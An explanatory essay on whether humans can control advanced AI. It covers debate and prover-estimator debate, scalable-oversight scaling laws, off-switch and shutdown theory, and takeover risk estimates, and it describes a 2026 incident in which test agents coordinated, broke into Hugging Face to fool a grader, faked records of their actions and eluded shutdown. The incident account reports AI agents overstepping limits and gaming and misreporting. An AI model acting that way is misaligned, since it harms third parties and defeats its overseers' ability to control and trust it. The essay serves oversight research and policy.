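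Aguirre's third argument is that competition, the economic rewards of delegation and the possibility that AI systems will spread by themselves all undermine strong controls. These pressures are real, but apart from the spread of AI systems, they mostly affect whether people would use a method of control, not whether one could exist. Aguirre notes that governments have made enormous efforts to control their most powerful weapons. He also concedes that people might in theory control a superintelligence by formally verifying it and expanding its abilities gradually and very carefully, although AI developers would have to reverse nearly all their current priorities to do so.

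### Whether control is logically impossible

Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, makes a more ambitious claim, that humans could not control a superintelligence in any possible world. In a shortened form, the argument is:

1. A superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than every human.
2. Anyone who limits what a superintelligence can do must be at least as intelligent as it is.
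3. A human who limited a superintelligence would therefore be at least as intelligent as it is.
4. This contradicts the definition, so no human can limit a superintelligence.

The argument depends almost entirely on its second premise, and Rudnick discusses an obvious reason to doubt it. A parasitic fungus, which has no brain, can take over an ant's muscles and make it climb a plant and bite into a leaf, where the fungus grows out of the ant's body. Rudnick replies that the premise covers only superintelligences and that limits may stop working above some threshold of intelligence, but he admits that nobody knows why there would be such a threshold. Without a reason for one, the premise comes close to assuming the conclusion.

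Rudnick also compares control to a game of chess against AlphaZero, a program that no human can beat. He grants that a person might win if they had days for each move and AlphaZero had minutes, or if a stronger computer helped them, but he calls these "cheats". Overseers are allowed both advantages, since they can spend a month examining a decision that took the AI a second and can use other AI systems.

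Rudnick considers two further objections: that people could give an AI a goal before it became superintelligent, and that a superintelligence might agree to human limits. In favour of the first, Rudnick discusses an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Bostrom, in which Gandhi would refuse to press a button that made him want to kill people, because he does not want people killed. An AI might protect its original goal for the same reason. Rudnick answers that neither case gives people "significant" control, which must last as long as the AI does. A brain injury could have changed Gandhi's values, and a cosmic ray could alter the AI's memory.

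But the possibility that a limit will fail does not make control logically impossible. To prove that it is, Rudnick would have to show that every limit fails in every possible world, including those in which no cosmic ray ever strikes. His standard is also so strict that a driver with good brakes would not control a car, because the brakes might fail. He is more convincing about agreement, because if a limit lasts only as long as the AI accepts it, people are relying on the AI's goodwill.

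### Checking can be easier than producing

An overseer doesn't have to be able to do a system's work to check it. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 2,183, but they could confirm in seconds that 37 times 59 is right. Someone who couldn't solve a crossword can usually see that the finished grid fits the clues.

Computer-checked proofs are the best example of a weak overseer checking a much stronger system. A mathematician or an AI writes the proof in a formal language, and a fairly simple program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic. This check requires no mathematical talent and works the same way however brilliant or dishonest the proof's author is. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, but that is usually far easier than finding the proof.

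Many important decisions can't be proved correct by a set of rules, and their effects may take years to appear. If an AI recommends closing a county's smallest hospital, for example, it may be years before anyone knows how patients were affected. Most research plans, military strategies and budgets are similar. A person can check the arithmetic in them, but the decisions also depend on judgements about what will happen and what matters.

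Confirming that something has no faults can also be harder than recognising a fault that has been pointed out. A reviewer might have to read 50,000 lines of code to be confident that none of them sends patient records to a stranger. If a second AI flagged line 31,207 for doing so, the reviewer could check that line in a few minutes.

### Two AIs before a weaker judge

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question while a weaker judge decides which is right. Training rewards the winner. Irving and his colleagues hoped that lying would be a losing strategy, because the other debater would expose the lie.

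Suppose an AI called Alice claims that there are 78,498 prime numbers below one million, and an AI called Bob disagrees. The judge can test whether a single number is prime but does not have time to test a million. Alice must therefore split her total into two counts, such as 41,538 primes below 500,000 and 36,960 above. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong, and Bob picks a wrong one. Alice splits that count in the same way, and after 20 rounds only one number is left for the judge to test. If Alice's total was right, she can give true counts in every round and win whatever Bob picks.

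*AI safety via debate* uses a similar game to illustrate a general theorem. Computer scientists sort problems into classes by the time or memory needed to solve them. A judge working alone can solve problems in the class P, where the time needed grows only moderately with the size of the problem. With one AI supplying evidence, the judge can also handle NP, where every "yes" answer has a proof that is quick to check. With two AIs debating, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which includes P, NP and problems such as finding perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns.

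The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge never makes a mistake about the small question at the end. Real AI systems do not play perfectly, and human judges have biases that a skilled debater could learn to exploit, which researchers call "judge hacking".

### Arguments too tangled to judge

Bob can expose a false total only if he knows which half of Alice's claim is wrong. If he guesses, he has a one-in-two chance of picking the right half in each round, and about a one-in-a-million chance of following the error through all 20 rounds. Alice could then win with a false answer even though Bob was sure it was false.

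The obfuscated arguments problem occurs when a dishonest debater divides an easy question into parts so difficult that the opponent cannot find the mistake, even if both know there is one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports that the problem arose naturally in earlier experiments. One earlier solution required debaters to write out their whole argument in a form that a person could judge. For a large program, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works, so debate would no longer save the AI from explaining everything.

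Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead change Bob's task so that he no longer has to find Alice's mistake. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. Alice must then choose a probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. If she has hidden her mistake so well that neither of them can find it, she cannot show that Bob's doubts are unreasonable, and he wins.

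Suppose Alice has written a large program and says it works. Bob may not be able to find a fault, but he can often tell from the program's structure where faults are likely and give a low probability to her claims about those parts. If the program works, Alice can win by supplying enough tests. If it fails in a way neither of them can identify, she has no reliable way to show that Bob is too pessimistic.

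Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computing power. An honest prover can also win against any dishonest estimator if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts do not change the conclusion much.

A conclusion that depends on 100 independent steps, each 99.9% likely to be right, is about 90% likely to be right. If each step is only 99% likely to be right, the figure falls to about 37%. People can rarely distinguish 99% from 99.9%, so an argument like this is unstable. An argument supported by 100 separate tests, any 60 of which would be enough, is much more stable. The method rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, so it errs on the side of caution but may be of little use for questions that only unstable arguments can answer.

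Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published the method in 2025, but their main theorem had an error in its definition of stability. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and became co-authors of the corrected version in July 2026. Experts can make mistakes about the guarantees too, although other experts caught this one within about a year.

The corrected guarantee still depends on people judging the small questions correctly and on each answer having a supporting argument they could check piece by piece. Even then, the guarantee is only that the system will correctly answer almost all questions of the kind used in training. That would be excellent for a system whose mistakes are independent and recoverable, but much less so for one that needs to deceive its overseers only once.

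### How often oversight succeeds across a gap

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to measure how oversight gets harder as the capability gap grows. They had AI models of different strengths play four games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini".

- Mafia: five villagers, all Guards, try to identify the one secret Mafia member among them. At night the Mafia member eliminates a player, and by day everyone still in the game discusses whom to vote out.
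- Debate: two debaters argue for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge, who is the Guard, tries to pick the right one.
- Backdoor Code: the Houdini adds a hidden fault to a program. The program must still pass its original tests, go wrong on an input that the Houdini chooses, and not arouse the Guard's suspicion.
- Wargames: the Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and the Guard plays the company's monitor. Another model narrates what happens over five imaginary months and decides whether the AI escaped.

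Engels and colleagues rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If a Guard has a rating of *G* and a Houdini has a rating of *H*, the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

If the Houdini is 400 points ahead, the exponent is 1 and the Guard's chance is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. If they have the same rating, the chance is 50%.

Success rates at a 400-point gap were not all 9% because the gap is in general ability rather than skill at a particular game. Engels and colleagues took general ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models, and estimated how much a higher rating improved performance in each role in each game. The last column of the table uses the Elo formula for a single game to convert the success rates back into a gap in skill.

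| Game | Overseer's success at a 400-point general gap | Gap in a single game that would give the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% | About 320 points |
| Debate | 51.7% | Overseer about 10 points ahead |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | About 380 points |
| Wargames | 9.4% | About 390 points |

At this gap, the judge's 51.7% success rate in Debate is hardly better than guessing, since tossing a coin would give the right answer half the time, though it is far higher than the rates in the other games. More encouragingly, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no better at defeating the judge, presumably because each faced an equally persuasive opponent. In Mafia, too, general ability helped the villagers more than the Mafia member.

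The pattern was the opposite in Backdoor Code, where general ability helped attackers considerably more than inspectors. Stronger attackers won more often because they more often wrote a fault that worked at all, not because they hid their faults better. That advantage should shrink once every attacker can write a working fault.

These success rates already include the benefit of working in stages, which Engels and colleagues call nested oversight. People use a trusted model to check a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model and checks a stronger one still. Smaller gaps between models make each check easier, but every check has to succeed, so adding stages can help or hurt.

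Suppose people want to oversee a system 1,000 points above their trusted model in general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill as both overseer and opponent. The table compares a game that favors neither side with one that gives the overseer an 800-point advantage over an equally able opponent.

| Game | One step of 1,000 points | Five steps of 200 points |
|---|---|---|
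| No advantage | 0.3% | 0.08% |
| Overseer has an 800-point advantage | 24% | 86% |

Overseeing in stages helps a great deal, but only if the task already favours the overseer. Engels and colleagues recommend designing oversight tasks that favour the overseer and in which extra intelligence helps overseers more than the systems they oversee. A proof checker is close to the ideal, because even a more intelligent author cannot get a false step past it.

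Even 86% would be far too low for a system that could do irreversible harm. As Engels and colleagues point out, American regulators want the risk of core damage at a nuclear reactor to stay below one in 10,000 a year. People might also have to repeat the process with every new generation of AI. If they did this once a year, with a 10% chance each time of losing control for good, the chance of still having control would fall to half in about six and a half years. With a 1% chance each time, that would take about 69 years.

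These games are much simpler than real oversight. Engels and colleagues told the models to deceive, and overseeing such a model may differ from overseeing one that has its own reasons to deceive. People could often easily spot the faults hidden in the code, and the models described their escapes to a narrator instead of carrying them out. The success rates are therefore poor forecasts for any real system. The trend is more useful. With a fixed overseer, success generally fell as the other system became stronger, and a superintelligence could be far more than 400 points ahead of its overseer.

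### Newer experiments and what companies use

Experiments with newer models have given mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared judges' accuracy before and after a debate. People improved, but most of the weaker AI judges had no comparable gain. In one version of the experiment, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises an earlier experiment, which found that weak models can judge stronger ones in some conditions but fail when the gap in ability is too large.

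If debate helps people more than it helps weak AI judges, that supports the original proposal, which was meant for human judges. But people can judge only a tiny share of what AI systems produce, and they often stop paying attention. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were well behind the best models by December 2026, so newer AI judges may do better, though they will also have to judge stronger debaters.

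The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), is the broadest recent assessment of these methods. It came out of a conference that May and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of frontier AI companies. They call debate a promising research subject but warn that it "might not scale to superhuman systems".

Bengio and colleagues report that frontier companies increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, but they name no company that relies on debate. Google DeepMind employs some of the researchers who developed prover-estimator debate, which suggests the company is interested in the method but doesn't show that it uses it. Companies are known to use simpler methods, such as Anthropic's classifier that blocks dangerous commands and its systems for flagging suspicious records. These can catch a lot of bad behaviour,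 but they come with no guarantee like the ones researchers have proved for debate.

The contributors' main concern about this practice is that nobody has verified that the overseeing systems are aligned. If a company's monitors share a fault with the models they monitor, the company might not notice the problem. One proposal is to use overseers that pursue no goals and only estimate the probability that a proposed action would break a rule, so that people can block the action if the probability is too high. Other researchers assume that a model may be hostile and study how people and weaker but more trusted models could together prevent it from doing harm.

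Bengio and colleagues also warn against treating every advance in scalable oversight as an advance in safety. A method that helps weaker judges train a stronger system can also help a company build systems that people cannot reliably monitor. If the company responds to each improvement in oversight by building a more capable model, the gap between the overseer and the system may never shrink.

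## Losing control without choosing to

If AI systems keep improving faster than the methods for overseeing them, people could lose control of one without anyone choosing to. The system would be using power that nobody granted it and that nobody could readily take back. If a hospital's AI purchasing agent signs a bad contract, the hospital loses money but can cancel the agent's access the same afternoon. The hospital would lose control if the agent obtained a bank login that nobody gave it and copied itself onto machines outside the hospital.

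*The Oversight Game* (2025), a mathematical study of when an agent should defer to people, borrows a distinction between active and passive loss of control. Active loss occurs when a system deliberately subverts human commands, and researchers disagree about how likely developers are to build a system that resists correction. Passive loss occurs when people trust a system too much, or when its decisions become too many or too complex to follow. It usually results from people's own choices, such as a reviewer's habit of clicking "approve".

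### Why an AI might avoid being stopped

An AI can have a reason to avoid shutdown even without a survival instinct. If a hospital tells an agent to keep surgical gloves in stock, the agent can't do so once somebody switches it off, so plans in which it keeps running will usually get more gloves delivered. The same is true if the aim is to cure a disease or make money. Continued operation, money and access to other systems are useful for almost any aim, even if the AI doesn't value them for their own sake.

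The argument assumes that the system chooses actions by how well they serve some aim, that shutdown would leave that aim unfinished, and that the system can foresee a shutdown and act to prevent it. It also assumes that resisting would help that aim more than hurt it. An agent that expects people to catch it and retrain it may do better by complying.

Critics mostly dispute the assumption about aims. Developers train a model by reinforcing behaviour that scores well, which need not produce a system that compares every possible future by how well it serves one aim. A chatbot stops after answering a question and does not try to prolong the conversation to answer more. Training can reinforce stopping on request like any other behaviour. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accepts that continued operation can be useful to an AI, but denies that every capable AI must therefore seek power or resist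 intervention.

This objection refutes the claim that any capable AI would resist shutdown, but it is less reassuring about the agents that companies are now trying to build. Developers reward persistence on long tasks because an agent that gives up at the first obstacle is a poor product. An agent trained to get past obstacles may treat an overseer as another obstacle.

### The off-switch game

In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, used a simple game to show when a machine would have an incentive not to disable its off switch. The machine's only goal is to satisfy one person's preferences, but it has incomplete information about them. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

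Suppose the hospital's agent could change glove suppliers. There is a probability of 0.8 that the change would be worth +10 to the hospital and a probability of 0.2 that it would be worth −20, because the new gloves might cause allergies. Acting at once is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the agent defers to a purchasing manager who never errs, the manager approves the good change and blocks the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The agent gains 4 by leaving the decision to the manager, whose answer tells it something it didn't know.

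Real managers make mistakes. Let *q* be the chance that the manager gets the decision wrong, either by blocking a good change or by approving a bad one. Deferring is then worth

0.8 × (1 − *q*) × 10 − 0.2 × *q* × 20 = 8 − 12*q*.

This equals 4, the value of acting at once, when *q* is one third. If the manager errs more often than that, the agent does better, by its own calculation, to stop deferring.

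The threshold falls quickly as the agent becomes more confident in its own judgement. In the table, the payoffs stay the same and only the probability that the action is good changes.

| Agent's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a person who never errs | Error rate above which the agent stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
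| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

A system with much better judgment than its overseer would be near the bottom of the table, where even an excellent overseer makes too many mistakes to be worth consulting. Debate and other methods that help weak judges could lower the overseer's error rate, but that rate would have to fall as fast as the system's own uncertainty.

If the agent really is right 99% of the time and the manager errs 10% of the time, the hospital gains when the agent ignores the manager, because acting is worth 9.7 and deferring about 8.9. This is a small example of the case for handover. But if the agent is overconfident and such actions are good only 80% of the time, acting is worth 4 and deferring 6.8, so ignoring the manager leaves the hospital 2.8 worse off. The manager can't easily tell which situation the hospital is in.

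The game's assumptions also exclude the most worrying case, in which the agent has some other aim, such as getting a high score on a test. Such an agent learns nothing useful from a person's decision to stop it, so the switch is only an obstacle to its aim.

### The shutdown problem

The philosopher Elliott Thornley works on the shutdown problem, which is how to design an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, does not try to cause or prevent the press, and is otherwise good at its job. A solution would let developers switch off a system even if they had given it the wrong aim.

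A bonus for shutting down makes an agent indifferent to shutdown only if developers adjust it exactly for every change in circumstances. Suppose the agent assigns a value of 5 to running until Friday and 3 to shutting down today. It would give up anything worth less than 2 to keep people from pressing the shutdown button. If the developers add a bonus of 2 for shutting down, the two outcomes become equal. But if a large order then raises the value of running until Friday to 6, the agent would give up almost 1 to keep people from pressing the button. If the order falls through and running is worth only 4, it would give up almost 1 to get somebody to press it.

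Thornley proved that the difficulty is general. Agents whose preferences meet a few conditions that look harmless will often try to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed, even when they have to give something up to do it. The more they care about the distant future, the more they will sacrifice. One of the conditions is that, given any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or values both exactly equally.

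His remedy is to build agents that lack some preferences. A student may have no preference between becoming a nurse and becoming a carpenter, and still have none if carpenters' pay goes up by a dollar. If the two careers were exactly tied, the extra dollar would settle the choice. An agent could prefer more gloves to fewer in any week it runs, but have no preference between a short run and a long one. It would then have no reason to give anything up to delay its shutdown.

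This approach does not require the developers to have chosen the right aim, a considerable advantage over the off-switch game. But the training method must produce such gaps in preference, and the gaps must persist as the agent becomes more capable. The first experiments used very small agents moving around simple grids, a much simpler task than running a hospital's supply chain.

### When the agent chooses whether to ask

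*The Oversight Game* extends the off-switch game from a single decision to a long series. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and the person simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The person can change or stop an action only if the agent asks and the person is overseeing. The researchers deliberately included no way to override an agent that acts without asking, to represent situations in which forcing an agent to stop is impractical or impossible.

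Under two assumptions, it can be proved that whenever an agent benefits from asking a person less, the person is no worse off. The first is that any gain the agent makes by changing its own behaviour raises a score it shares with the person by the same amount. The second is that being asked is a burden, so apart from the shared score, the person never does better because the agent asked. Suppose the agent gains 3 by acting alone instead of asking. The shared score then rises by 3, and nothing else in the person's payoff falls, so the person gains at least 3 as well.

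The shared score is a very strong assumption, because it already provides much of what people want from alignment. The researchers treat it as a specification that designers should build into the rewards. Designers might manage that for a layer of software around a tool, but it would be much harder for a system whose aims emerged from training in a form that nobody can read.

The experiments are more encouraging about weak overseers. In one, an agent had learned a route across a grid before the researchers added lava. The overseer didn't know where the agent was going and could only pick at random among moves that avoided the lava. Through trial and error, the agent learned to ask the overseer when it was near lava, and the overseer learned to pay attention there. The agent reached its goal without touching the lava. In another experiment, two language models learned the same roles on everyday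 tasks, such as managing a smart lock that might let in the wrong guests, and safety violations fell. The overseer only had to recognise danger, which is easier than knowing the best route. But the lava was in plain view, and the agent had no reason to hide it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Agents did have such a reason in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the best-documented case so far of AI systems acting outside human direction. The main accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), with an accompanying technical report, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

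OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. The instructions allowed agents to exploit only that flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days, and intended each to work alone. Many had no chance of succeeding. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and the test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the required way.

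Agents stuck on these tasks found a way to leave each other messages. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the resulting message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Around 95% of those involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI already offered to the public.

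The attack resulted from a misunderstanding. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden strings without solving the tasks. They had also read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check how each agent got its answer. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how to fool the grader. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting what they already had.

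Many agents noted in their reasoning that this was outside their task, but recognising that seldom stopped them. One paused for that reason, then continued when another agent posted its approval with a six-minute deadline. Some refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data. But of the 533 agents that had already been on the message board for at least four hours, over 90% joined in.

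The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why, though it suspects some outside process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July, before OpenAI had noticed the attack.

### The missed warnings

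OpenAI had had several chances to prevent it. The dates in this table come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What people learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp the importance of the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run and its message board | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run |
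| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and staff found that someone had gained administrator access to it | OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an unknown party had attacked it with AI agents | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer concerned about its own data |
| 19 July | An alert revealed agents inside OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and connected them to the attack on 20 July |

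Hugging Face therefore noticed the breach first. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Hugging Face credited its own AI with an integral part in the detection.

The entry for 27 June, two weeks before the attack, is the most troubling. The monitoring worked, and the staff identified the cause. They had enough control to stop the run but didn't use it, so a more sensitive alarm would not have helped.

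Regaining control also took more than a week. On 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July they had reported every job using that family of models shut down, but they later found one more version, which they stopped on 29 July. They had missed it even though the company was looking for its own models on its own machines. Shutting down an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done. The agents that set off the alarm on 19 July ran on a different model altogether, and they had got in with keys that earlier agents had left behind.

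Since then, OpenAI has required automated monitoring of models' written reasoning whenever it trains or tests a model at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above with tools. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default that let the June run continue, and it may be the most valuable change. OpenAI has also isolated its tests more securely, and it is training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

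OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company refined its monitors with examples from this incident while investigating it, so their success here is little evidence of how well they would do on an unfamiliar one.

### How much the incident shows

The agents were trying to get a high test score, and neither report found that they were trying to gain lasting independence. OpenAI had also run them without some of the safeguards that its customers' systems have. In a test it designed afterwards, OpenAI found that its production setup could cut the tendency to break into outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The company regained control after limited damage.

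The agents' attitude to being stopped is useful evidence on the argument about shutdown. Several volunteered for experiments that would end their own runs but might help the others. Most of these had little budget left or believed they had already disqualified themselves, and one reasoned that its prospects were "near zero". Another agent, which still had a chance of passing, removed a risky experiment just before submitting its answer. In their reasoning, the agents valued continued operation only while it could still raise a score, which is what the instrumental argument predicts and a survival instinct would not produce. Because the agents cooperated, the work could also continue after any one of them had stopped.

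About 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contained faked records of the agents' own actions. The faked records were all small and obvious tests. Greenblatt, one of the investigators, reports in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans, and that their target was the automated grader. That is somewhat reassuring about their aims, but a record good enough to fool a grader could also fool a person who relied on it.

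The outside investigators OpenAI brought in had difficulty overseeing an AI themselves. They had six days on site and some 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They did not catch it lying but said they might not have noticed if it had lied. The dates, the number of agents and the main events are well supported, but the accounts of why particular agents acted as they did are less certain.

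Some researchers see the incident as a warning of worse to come. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, asked in Booth's article what people should expect of much more powerful models if companies cannot contain this one. An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander calls the incident a textbook example of an AI pursuing success at a task in ways its creators did not intend. Platformer quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, as writing that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

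Others see a security failure that competent engineers could have prevented. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit systems like those in nuclear plants, told Booth that the test environment was never truly sealed, because the agents could connect to a service for downloading software. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect such systems from the internet. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calls the incident a systems problem more than an alignment problem and dislikes accounts that treat the agents like people. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* blames operators who did not monitor or prepare for unauthorised activity, though the company sells security services and has an interest in that diagnosis. The instructions had ruled out every route but one, so the security expert Katie Moussouris goes too far when she writes that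 the model did exactly what it was told.

Both sides are right about the July attack. A properly sealed environment would have stopped it, and models that followed their instructions would not have attempted it. The two sides disagree about what happens as models improve. The security reading is hopeful because it implies that known methods would be enough if companies paid for them, and the table of missed warnings supports it. But the agents also used previously unknown flaws, so keeping software up to date would not have stopped them. Only cutting the connection would have, and a purchasing agent cannot do its job without access to suppliers.

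The incident is therefore strong evidence that a leading company was running capable agents carelessly, and that the agents would do something they could recognise as off limits. It is much weaker evidence about whether a careful organisation could keep control of a superintelligence. The security researcher Joshua Saxe told Scientific American that the testing was routine. In his view, the models had become capable enough for a failed test to affect real systems.

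### Estimates of takeover and extinction

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed debate, told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Forbes Australia's report on the event, the worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. The agents in July did this. Christiano gave no number in that sentence, but in 2023 he had put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, with no three-year limit.

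Takeover and extinction are different outcomes, but people often quote estimates of one as if they were estimates of the other. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people could permanently lose influence over the future yet survive and even prosper. Anyone arguing that AI would cause extinction must also explain why nobody would survive anywhere, given how widely people are scattered and how differently they live. The paper gives no probability for either outcome.

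Carlsmith originally estimated about a 5% chance of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI. He multiplied the probabilities of six steps leading to it, assuming each time that the earlier steps had happened.

| Step | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build AI with advanced skills that plans and acts strategically, at a reasonable cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
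| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The method lets critics see which step they disagree with. Somebody who thinks the first step is now certain gets about 8%, and somebody who also doubles the figure for the difficulty of alignment gets about 16%. But each figure is still a judgement. People also tend to avoid numbers close to 100%, and multiplying six cautious figures can make a likely outcome look improbable.

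In a 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists in AI risk gave a median estimate of 3% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. "Superforecasters", people with excellent records of forecasting politics and economics, gave about 0.4%. Months of argument between the two groups did little to bring their estimates closer.

| Who | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover within three years | "High" |
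| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, 2026 | AI wipes out humanity within ten years | More than 10% |
| Alexander, as Pinker reports | AI causes human extinction | 20% to 33% |
| Carlsmith, 2022 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | More than 10% |
| AI specialists in the tournament, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.4% (median) |

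Nobody can derive such figures from past frequencies, because no AI has ever taken over. People who expect a catastrophe are more likely to go into AI safety, which probably raises the estimates from that field. The superforecasters do not have that bias, but their track records come from questions that were settled within a few years. Both groups in the tournament thought an AI was unlikely to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but one did. Their extinction estimates predate all the systems that worry Christiano.

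The two readings of the Hugging Face incident change these estimates by different amounts. Suppose somebody put the chance of an eventual takeover at 10% before July 2026. If they think such an attack was twice as likely in a world heading for takeover as in one that isn't, their odds double from 1:9 to 2:9, and their estimate rises to about 18%. If they agree with Khlaaf that a badly sealed test would have failed in either world, they should consider the attack almost equally likely in both and stay close to 10%.

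## Rules and outside checks that change the incentives

Engineers already know how to seal off a test environment, and a sealed one would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. But a company that takes the time to do this properly falls behind rivals that don't bother. A rule can change that if it passes three tests:

- Cost: whoever gives up control must lose more by it than they gain.
- Detection: somebody must notice while people can still undo the step.
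- Coverage: the rule must bind rivals too.

The less likely a violation is to be detected, the larger the fine needed to deter it. Suppose a company would gain $100 million by letting AI agents run its research without human review. If outsiders have a 50% chance of noticing, a $200 million fine cancels the expected gain. If they have a 10% chance, the fine has to be $1 billion, and at 1% it has to be $10 billion. Detection also has to come early, because even a huge fine won't deter someone who expects to be out of the courts' reach before it falls due, such as the leader of an AI-enabled coup.

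A rule that covers too few developers can do harm. In the race model, the leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks, so a rule that slows only the leader can make a disaster more likely.

### Evaluators inside the company

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that is not enough. A misaligned model could do harm inside the company long before release, for instance by corrupting the training of its successor. Much of the danger also depends on company practices rather than the model, such as whether monitors cover every use and what staff do after an alarm. And models can sometimes tell when they are being tested and may then behave differently. The Hugging Face attack illustrates the first two problems,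 since most of the agents ran on an internal research model and staff had let an earlier run continue after an alert.

In embedded evaluation, outsiders work inside the company for weeks or months and follow its models through training, testing and internal use. To do this well, they need much the same access as employees: versions of the model saved during training, the training data, the model's written reasoning, the monitoring records and conversations with staff. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which the evaluators try to verify or refute. Apollo warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators get poor access or few resources, or if companies give the findings little weight.

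Anthropic was the first to pledge employee-level access for independent evaluators, and Sam Altman promised on 12 September 2026 that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as participants.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo wants to know whether models try to subvert their own alignment, their successors' alignment or the company's controls. It planned to test four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, demanding tests didn't bring it out, models hadn't attempted it during internal use, and people could detect the reasoning behind it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms both sides announced.

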